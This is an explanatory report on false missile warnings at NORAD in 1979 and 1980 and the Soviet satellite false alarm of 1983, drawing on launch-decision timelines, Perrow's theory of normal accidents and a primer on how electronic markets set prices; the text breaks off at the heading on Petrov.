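# Near-catastrophes caused by simple automated systems in nuclear warning and financial markets

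## How automated warning and trading systems can turn a small error into a large one

A simple automated system is software or hardware that follows fixed rules, with no learning and no goals of its own. Governments use such systems to watch for missile launches, and financial firms use them to trade shares. In both fields, a small fault has sometimes grown into a much larger danger within minutes. In 1979 and 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian warning centre in Colorado, falsely reported Soviet missile attacks. According to the Arms Control Association, a newly installed Soviet system reported on 26 September 1983 that the United States had launched a small salvo of missiles. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market plunged and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. On 1 August 2012, a software fault ruined Knight Capital, a large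 US trading firm, in under an hour.

Each of the four cases shows how a small error in a rule-following machine can become a large one, and what can stop it. A near-catastrophe is an event in which a fault could have caused severe harm through a known path, but something prevented it. The term does not indicate how likely the harm was. A safeguard is any person, rule, device or procedure that prevents the harm.

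### From sensor to president

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect and report missile launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two US senators after the 1980 alarms, traces the path of a warning through the American system. Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. Some minutes later, ground radars detect the missile itself as a solid object in flight. Because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, a hot spot that resembles a rocket plume should trigger the satellite's sensor but not appear on radar. The design relies heavily on this independent confirmation. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four nuclear false alarms, three of which ended when satellites showed no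 sign of a massive attack.

In 1980 the data went to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites, and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, reported directly to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results. For submarine launches, an officer in Nebraska could therefore compare data directly from the sensors with what NORAD sent.

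Satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also detect many harmless events. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" among duty officers in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Over the same eighteen months, they counted another 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. The next step up, a threat assessment conference, brings in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officers called four of those. The last step, a missile attack conference, brings in the president, and nobody had called one by October 1980. False warnings are still an accepted risk. The Nautilus Institute (2026), summarising a redacted instruction from US Strategic Command, describes a doctrine for regional warning that accepts possible false warnings to gain time to alert.

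An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies for about half an hour. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of the launch arrangements, divided that half hour into steps in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after a Russian launch | Step in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume and send the data to the warning centres |
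| 4 | Warning teams must state their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If it is medium or high, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
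| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

On this timetable, the radars provide independent confirmation only after the president has heard the options. The president then has about seven minutes to think. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven, according to a colleague's memoir reprinted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Because the missiles' flight time is fixed, any delay in an early step reduces the time to think. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reaches a similar time limit by starting from the launch procedures, which take two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else.

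Missiles from submarines near the coast arrive much sooner. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that publishes declassified records, describes a 1981 Pentagon study that allowed 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the water and attacks on the command network. No combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time.

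Russian leaders have less warning time than American ones. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimated that a submarine attack from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it, and that one from the Pacific could do so with no warning. Postol (2022) later estimated that radar would give Russian leaders seven to eight minutes' warning of a submarine attack, a quarter to a third of what US leaders have.

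### Launch on warning and its alternatives

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has exploded, so that land-based missiles leave their silos before the attacker's warheads reach them. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined launch under attack the same way, as a launch between detection and the first impact. According to the National Security Archive, Blair distinguished the two terms. In his account, commanders who launched "under attack" would have waited for confirmation that an attack was in progress, though not for evidence of massive destruction.

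The slower alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. This avoids having to launch on the basis of a sensor reading alone, but it requires weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, reportedly told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if avoiding it required 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

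Supporters of a fast launch argued that it would help deter an attack. Harold Brown, later Carter's Secretary of Defense, wrote around 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet strike on the missile fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The objection is that a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back. A 1978 Pentagon study added that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but, as a matter of policy, should not have to.

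The war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979 contained an option to launch Minuteman missiles under attack. That autumn Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, of the White House national security staff, asked for its removal. He wrote that US warning systems were "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are ..." He also objected that the strike could provoke a major Soviet response while gaining little, because its targets were Soviet silos that would already be empty and some conventional military sites. And if the president ordered a larger strike a few minutes later, explosions from the first would destroy many of the second strike's warheads, an effect planners call fratricide.

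His memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk. Within weeks, on 9 November, NORAD's computers reported a mass attack. The alarm partly supported Odom's first objection and partly weakened it, because the warning system had produced a false report of an attack but its satellites had helped to expose the error. Planners widened the option in the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning said the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Moscow unsure what it would do.

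Soviet practice is much harder to establish. Soviet planners at first thought their warning systems were too weak to support a quick launch. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to their posture once those systems improved, but no definitive documents are known.

### From order to price

A trade begins when an investor sends an order, usually through a broker, to an exchange. For each stock, the exchange's computer keeps an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. The bid is the highest price that any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest that any seller will accept. The exchange matches an order for immediate sale with the highest offer to buy. If that buyer wants fewer shares than are for sale in the order, the rest go to the next-highest offer.

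Suppose the book holds bids for 500 shares at $20.00, 300 at $19.98 and 200 at $19.90. Someone who sells 1,000 shares fills all three bids, gets an average of $19.97 a share, and leaves the price 0.5 per cent below $20.00. Now suppose the top two buyers cancel before the sale, leaving bids for 200 shares at $19.90 and then nothing until 800 at $19.00. The same order gets an average of $19.18 a share and leaves the price 5 per cent below $20.00. The company's value and the seller's intentions are the same in both cases. The price falls further in the second because there is less liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

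Market makers, firms that post a bid and an ask at the same time and earn the difference, supply much of a market's liquidity. A market maker that buys from a hurried seller has to hold the shares until another buyer appears, and it loses money if the price falls first. When prices move sharply or the data look wrong, the cautious choice is to stop quoting, so liquidity can disappear when sellers most need it.

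Futures contracts spread a fall in prices from one market to another. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a set date. A contract on a share index such as the S&P 500 lets a fund bet on, or insure against, a move in the whole market with one trade. If the contract becomes cheap relative to the shares in the index, traders can profit by buying the contract and selling the shares, which pushes share prices down too.

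Trading algorithms now send, change and cancel most orders by rule, in fractions of a second. Some split a large sale into small pieces, and others react to prices and volumes. A mistaken order changes prices and volumes just as a carefully considered one does, so a program that reacts to them cannot tell the two apart. Hart and Goldwater stressed that trained people judged the data at every step of the missile warning process, and that only people could order a response. In the market, by contrast, a program's order can become a completed trade without any human involvement, unless someone has built in a check.

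### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual engineering response to danger, fails in certain systems because their complexity makes failures inevitable. In a later encyclopaedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he wrote that every part of a system can fail, including the design, the procedures and the operators. Single failures are common and mostly manageable, but they can cause serious trouble when a system has two properties at once.

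A system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that its operators cannot understand in time. Such an accident is called "normal" because it arises from the system itself, however rare it is. In an interactively complex system, separate failures can combine in ways that no designer or training manual foresaw. Shared components, feedback loops and indirect readings add to this complexity. In a tightly coupled system, one step triggers the next so quickly that there is little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can cover for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled but simpler, because everyone can see what is happening when part of it fails.

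Perrow took the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 as his model. Four failures coincided, each of which the operators could have handled easily on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a set of course notes on Perrow's book, a relief valve stuck open and drained coolant for 140 minutes. The control panel gave only an indirect reading, a light indicating that the valve had received the signal to close.

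According to the same notes, a safety device adds ways to fail. A check valve, for example, is meant to stop liquid from flowing backwards in the pipe between two tanks, but it introduces two possible faults. Since the liquid nearly always flows the right way, the valve may sit for years without having to close, and debris or corrosion may then stop it from closing when the flow does reverse. It may also close and then stick, blocking the normal flow.

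A warning network has the same weakness at the point where data from its sensors are combined. NORAD's computers and telephone circuits handled the data after the sensors did, so a fault there could produce a warning of an attack that no sensor had reported. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas once called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal", and they may have been right, but that estimate did not cover faults in the computers and circuits. In June 1980 the false data travelled in a message meant to confirm that the lines were working.

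In an electronic market, the complexity comes from programs whose owners do not know one another's rules. The coupling comes from the speed of trading and the link between futures and shares. Safety devices can backfire in markets too. A rule that makes a market maker's program stop trading when prices look wrong protects the firm but reduces liquidity for everyone else. Perrow put military early warning on his chart of systems and later suggested adding global financial markets.

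Scholars of "high reliability" dispute Perrow's theory of normal accidents. They hold that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep complex systems safe, and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* criticizes Perrow for needless pessimism. Perrow himself used the label sparingly. He did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the *Challenger* shuttle disaster as normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Most accidents are preventable in this way, so investigators should rule out plain negligence before blaming complexity.

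### Three questions to ask of every case

Investigators can usually determine what failed by examining hardware, logs and testimony, but the broken part may matter less than the decision that left everything else depending on it.

A second sensor, a market rule or a skeptical officer may have stopped the error, and it matters whether that safeguard would work again or just happened to work once.

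The hardest of the three questions is how likely severe harm would have been if that safeguard had failed, because it concerns events that did not happen. After the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a comparable disaster because, as Perrow explained, a catastrophe also needs the right wind, a population close by and no warning, and those conditions had not come together.

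The chance that a fault causes severe harm is the chance that the safeguard fails multiplied by the chance that harm then follows. In a hypothetical case where officers catch nine in ten false alarms and leaders would launch on one in a hundred of those that get through, one false alarm in a thousand leads to war. But an international crisis can raise both probabilities at once. If officers then catch only half of false alarms and leaders would launch on one in ten of the rest, one false alarm in twenty leads to war.

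## False missile warnings at NORAD, 1979 and 1980

The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from a computer system called 427M, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD began planning it in 1966, as soon as its underground command post there opened. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes 84 computers running more than 10 million software instructions. Some tracked satellites and debris, others processed and displayed missile warnings, and a communications segment handled every message entering or leaving the mountain. GAO considered this segment the most critical part of the system.

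The auditors blamed 427M's weaknesses on divided management and on a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs to make NORAD use the military's standard command computers. Those computers were poorly suited to responding to data as it arrived. NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of its software resources, adapting the standard software, and it postponed 49 missile-warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. Eight contractors answered to four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The system was due in 1976, but the date slipped to November 1981. During the delay, NORAD relied on it for live warnings while programmers were still testing software on it.

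Hart and Goldwater attributed much of the delay to federal purchasing rules, which applied to missile-warning computers and payroll computers alike. GAO disagreed, finding that NORAD had acquired 427M in the normal time, 34 months, and that the delay came afterwards, while NORAD was building the system. GAO found no purchasing rule that had caused a false alarm. It blamed faulty operating procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings.

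### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack that programmers were using to test the 427M computer system appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a 2020 National Security Archive collection of declassified records. The attack was convincing because it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). It also appeared at other command posts at the same time, so it did not look like a local fault.

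Harold Brown, by then Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to Carter in a secret memorandum. Odom forwarded it with a short summary in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). 427M automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor Brown was on board.

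The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them detected nothing. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon, who received some of the sensor data directly, noticed the mismatch within a minute, and staff at NORAD began to notice it at about the same time. They concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real.

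Brown told Carter that commanders had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, wrote that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's account is more credible. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret less than two weeks after the event, and he listed the fighter and command-aircraft launches among the problems that needed attention.

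The false warning in 1979 came from a simulation that NORAD was running as a software test. Investigators never established how its data reached the live display, though a review board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents spent four months on the question. Hartinger (1980), writing as NORAD's commander, reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure of the device involved, a "Message Generator Recorder". He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported instead, from Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake. On the fortieth anniversary, UPI (2019) still described the event as a launch drill that NORAD's systems had misidentified as an attack.

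Brown had already assured Carter in November that the incident could not happen again, because NORAD had forbidden anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. The ban could work without anyone knowing how the data had reached the main system, but only if people obeyed it. A separate test site would have been more reliable. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart in December that the command had asked for an isolated test computer but did not get one for "lack of funds".

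### 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of those zeros with twos, so that a row of four zeros could become 2000 or 2020. The chip was in a communications multiplexer, a small computer that put NORAD's results into message form. Hart and Goldwater explained that the twos appeared in random positions in the message and at random command posts, so different posts saw attacks of different sizes.

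NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed a false missile, so its officers could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else.

The first sign was a six-second burst of false data on 28 May. *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's Department of Defense memorandum to Carter on all three incidents, states that 2,020 missiles appeared on the screen at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska. They disappeared before anyone took action, and NORAD began a technical inquiry.

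At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the same screen showed two missiles from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number had risen, and it soon reached 200. Staff in Nebraska telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless took less than two minutes to order the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start their engines. His instructions required this on any indication of an attack, because missiles from submarines could destroy aircraft on the ground within minutes. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter had read it, the commander in chief of Strategic Air Command called off the preparations, telling the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft. None of the aircraft had taxied.

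Six minutes after the first false display, Nebraska's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference. By the time he raised it to a threat assessment conference, all four command posts were convinced that the data were false. He raised it to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat.

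Calling the threat assessment conference set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. Near Washington, the president's command aircraft taxied into position for take-off before the Pentagon's watch officer held it there. According to NORAD's chronology, published by the National Security Archive, the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported missile indications. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later.

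Officers had reason to disbelieve the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and the command posts' screens showed different attacks. In November the simulated raid had followed a plausible plan and appeared at several posts at once, so officers had to rely more on the sensors that time.

After the alarm, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the source of the error. The error returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. Technicians had added a program to catch erroneous messages, but it missed this one. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, and its crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the warning, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

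Investigators were fairly sure that the chip was at fault, but never certain. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip or its pins as the cause. Ford Aerospace, which carried out one of them with NORAD's engineers, still concluded that the chip was to blame. In July, according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark. The message format was a more serious weakness than the chip. Chip failures are common, but this one looked like an attack only because NORAD tested its lines with blank attack warnings.

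### Five conferences and many lesser alarms

GAO listed five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980.

| Date | What officers saw | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported a missile from a submarine | A rocket body in low orbit, about to fall back to Earth |
| 9 November 1979 | Displays showed a mass attack | Simulated attack data in the live system |
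| 15 March 1980 | One of several missiles launched near the Kuril Islands seemed to threaten North America | Soviet troop training |
| 3 June 1980 | Displays in Nebraska and at the Pentagon showed changing numbers of missiles | A faulty chip |
| 6 June 1980 | The displays showed false missiles again | The same chip, during a test |

Hart and Goldwater listed only the first four, and they were probably right. Brown reported only a missile display conference on 6 June. The same day, Odom wrote in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the alarm had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference.

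The October alarm came two days after the war plan with the launch-under-attack option took effect. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that one of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. He added that, under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have brought Brzezinski and Brown into the call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes Odom wondering what to do with the four or five minutes that remained. The official explanation is also less certain than it appears in the table. Two days after the alarm, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) wrote that a decaying space object now seemed less probable, and that the radar's software should have been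 able to tell such an object from a missile.

In March 1980, the warning system detected real missiles. Early in a flight, the system can calculate only the range of places where a missile might land, known as a threat fan, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), Strategic Air Command changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft began to roll. Officers ended the threat assessment conference five minutes after it began, having determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

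Such conferences had happened before. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) described one in June 1978 that lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error at a radar. An attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because that radar was among the last sensors a real missile would have reached.

The lesser alarms were becoming more frequent. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, a rise from about three every two weeks to more than five. The routine conferences all followed either a real physical signal or an adjustment to a sensor. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such faults before June 1980.

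### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning and told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling Carter, and told Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he planned to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

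The National Security Archive in 2012 dated this call to 9 November 1979. Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, matches that alarm. But most of the other details fit 3 June 1980 better. Odom commented on the Pentagon's conference that night, "I monitored the call last night – eerie," in a record that the National Security Archive released in 2020. Gates's figures of 250 and 2,200 are closer to the 200 and 2,020 shown on the screen in Nebraska in June than to the 1,400 in November. Bomber crews started their engines in June, whereas according to Brown no nuclear forces moved in November. Three telephone calls also fit more easily into the 32-minute alarm in June than into the six-minute one in November.

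Kimball revised his essay in March 2020 to reflect the new documents. He moved the call to 3 June but kept the simulation software as the cause, which again confuses the two alarms. Gates or Brzezinski had probably already confused them. That would be an ordinary slip of memory, and it does not mean the call never took place.

The famous detail that Brzezinski was a minute away from waking the president comes from a recollection that Gates published sixteen years later. Neither Brown's June memorandum to Carter nor the fact sheet that Brzezinski circulated mentions it. In June, NORAD told Strategic Air Command soon after the first false display that it saw no launches, and the command posts dismissed the data within minutes. If the recollection is accurate and refers to that alarm, Brzezinski, who was much nearer to the president, went on believing in the attack for longer. He was also convinced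 that the United States had to strike back. He had only the telephone to rely on and could not see the sensor displays that the officers who doubted the warning were looking at.

### The repairs

In September 1980, NORAD began using a separate test site, which it had failed to get funds for before the November 1979 alarm. The site was outside the mountain and cost $16 million. It duplicated the functions of 427M, so programmers no longer had to run simulated attacks on the live system. GAO concluded that an alarm like the one in November should not happen again.

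NORAD also replaced the blank attack warning with an ordinary communications test message. Since the new message had no field for the number of missiles, a stray digit could no longer resemble an attack. New programs tracked each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. NORAD's command post gained a display of outgoing warnings, and the commander in chief now had to release each one. After the June alarms, the command posts kept a telephone line permanently open so officers could immediately tell one another about a false display.

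Strategic Air Command also changed its instructions. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. This made crews less likely to respond to a false warning, but left bombers slightly less time to escape a real attack.

The repairs dealt with the faults inside 427M, but no repair could stop sensors from detecting ambiguous objects, and GAO expected alarms like those of October and March to happen again. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, noted that the network still used incompatible computers and that its main command centre still lacked an uninterruptible power supply, which GAO had been asking for since before the June alarms.

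### Brown's "human safeguards" and their critics

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that the warning system corrected errors before they could "cascade in a dangerous way" and that its design let human judgment override computer mistakes. By June 1980, he was calling the situation "very serious" and saying that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, though he still trusted the people. Time magazine later published parts of a memorandum in which he conceded that the automated system might occasionally produce misleading indications, but saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of them.

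Hart and Goldwater agreed that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. They considered starting the bombers' engines prudent, since senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before an attack. Warrior Maven, a defence website, relied on their report to call talk of a near miss "greatly exaggerated", noting that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. GAO considered the events more serious, writing that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The two views are compatible, because a diplomatic crisis can occur well short of a nuclear launch.

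After the officers had recognised the data as false, they spent some time in apparent confusion, looking for the source. Even Hart and Goldwater were uneasy about this, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that arrived behind a burst of stray data. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a true one.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan criticised officials' confidence in the command system. He treated the alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same faults might have led officials to launch the bombers, or do something worse, if Soviet missile tests had been under way or relations with Moscow had been at breaking point. He also thought that the Pentagon had learned too little. In his view, officials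 blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape instead of asking why the command system had such weaknesses, and they persuaded themselves that it was "foolproof".

In November and June, the satellites and radars showed no attack, which revealed that the alarms were false. A Soviet missile test at the same time would have weakened this safeguard, because the satellites would have detected real launches. The March alarm showed that one ordinary launch could trigger a threat assessment conference by itself. Still, a handful of test missiles would have looked nothing like the 1,400 on the screens, and most of the expected radar tracks would have been missing. The most likely result would have been a longer alarm rather than a war, but a longer alarm is dangerous when there is so little time to make a decision.

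Blair criticized the launch plans because he thought the option to launch under attack weakened older safeguards, such as the requirement to confirm that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already happened. The length of the alarms gives his argument some support. Officers needed nearly six minutes to dismiss the November warning, and a president might have had only about seven to decide on a response. However, the officers had serious doubts within the first minute and never brought Carter into the conference. Blair also reported that warning failures continued after 1980, though these did not lead to alerts.

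Odom had fought the launch-under-attack option since the autumn of 1979, and he saw the June alarms as a chance to act. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he asked for an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He wanted forces and a chain of command that could survive a very large attack, so that a president could respond at a time of his choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". But when a White House study of accidental nuclear war came up in July, he objected that it would turn the system into an "analysts' amusement park", according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

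### Brezhnev's protest and the fear of a chain reaction

On 14 November 1979 the Soviet ambassador delivered a message for Carter from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be "no errors in such matters". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had informed Carter or Brown during the alarm.

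Carter's advisers disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it the start of a propaganda campaign meant to take advantage of Carter, and he wanted a sharp answer. He warned that the campaign could affect decisions due the following month on nuclear missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, saw no reason to send another protest. He thought the Soviets had a point, because false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and he found the complacency about them disturbing. On 4 December an American official delivered the sharper version of the reply to the Soviet embassy, saying that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that US forces were under reliable control. The Soviets replied that their concern had been "profound and natural".

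The State Department told NATO governments that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert.

After the June alarms, the Soviet news agency Tass went further than Brezhnev and claimed that the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes (reported in the New Zealand newspaper Press, 1980). American evidence does not support a claim that strong, since the bombers never left their parking places and no one asked the president for an order.

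Journalists at the Pentagon raised a more plausible danger when they asked whether Soviet officers might see the American precautions on their own warning systems and respond with an alert, setting off a "chain reaction". A false reading in Nebraska could send up real aircraft, which Soviet sensors would correctly detect. If Soviet commanders then raised their own readiness, American sensors would correctly detect that too, and officers who had been doubting a computer would have true evidence of Soviet preparations. Independent confirmation offers little protection at that stage, because the sensors on both sides would be working properly.

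No chain reaction is known to have occurred in 1979 or 1980. Brezhnev's protest cited reports of the November alarm, and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert before newspapers reported it. When journalists pressed for an assurance that a chain reaction could not occur, a defence official declined to give one, saying of the Soviets, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

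## The Soviet satellite false alarm of September 1983

The Soviet warning system also had faults, and it had sent false alarms to Moscow before 1980. Its best-known false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a computer at a command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and then several more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and after the story came out in the 1990s, newspapers and a film called him the man who saved the world. Whether he did depends on what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the alarm as real.

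### How Oko looked for missiles

Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do. Detecting the launch itself from space might double that time, so the Soviet Union built a satellite system called Oko, Russian for "eye".

The simplest arrangement would have been a satellite fixed above the Americas. Pavel Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) gives two reasons Soviet designers chose otherwise. Such a satellite would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory, and early Oko satellites wore out too quickly to justify the more expensive launch. The designers instead used elongated orbits that took each satellite from about 600 km above the Earth to 39,700 km and back twice a day. Near the top of one of these loops, high above northern Europe,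 a satellite could watch the American missile fields for about six hours. Continuous coverage therefore needed at least four working satellites, and in September 1983 there were seven.

From that position, the missile fields lay at the edge of the visible Earth, so a rising missile soon appeared against black space. A satellite looking straight down would have had to detect it against sunlit clouds. The slanted line of sight also passed through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared light at some of the wavelengths that rocket exhaust emits most strongly. This absorption dimmed reflected sunlight, but it also hid the missile until it had climbed out of the lower atmosphere, at 10 to 40 km depending on the wavelength. Forden and colleagues concluded that the designers had given up roughly the first minute of a missile's flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

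The satellites sent their images directly to the command centre, Serpukhov-15, where a computer determined whether a bright spot was a launch. This computer raised the false alarm in September 1983. Operators could also look at pictures from smaller wide-angle telescopes, but only as an auxiliary check.

Oko had a poor record. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983. The military had formally accepted the system for service only in December 1982.

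### Sunlight on high clouds

The satellite watching that night, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, extended into space, would have hit the sun at the moment the alarm sounded. They suggested that high clouds over Malmstrom reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the glare. Oko's designers had chosen a slanting view to keep sunlight out of the sensor, but in this alignment that view let the reflected sunlight in.

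The authors called this a guess based on the orbit and the date. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a compatible conclusion by a Soviet commission, which reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

The computer reported one launch, then others, for a total of five. If the explanation is right, each new "missile" was another patch of cloud reflecting sunlight. The later reports added very little evidence, even though five looked more convincing than one, because they all came from the same satellite and program under the same sun.

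In 1984 the Soviet Union put an Oko satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, where it could observe the same missile fields from a different direction. It used the same kind of sensor as the earlier satellites, so it could not provide fully independent confirmation, but the sun was unlikely to dazzle sensors viewing from both directions at once.

### What Petrov did

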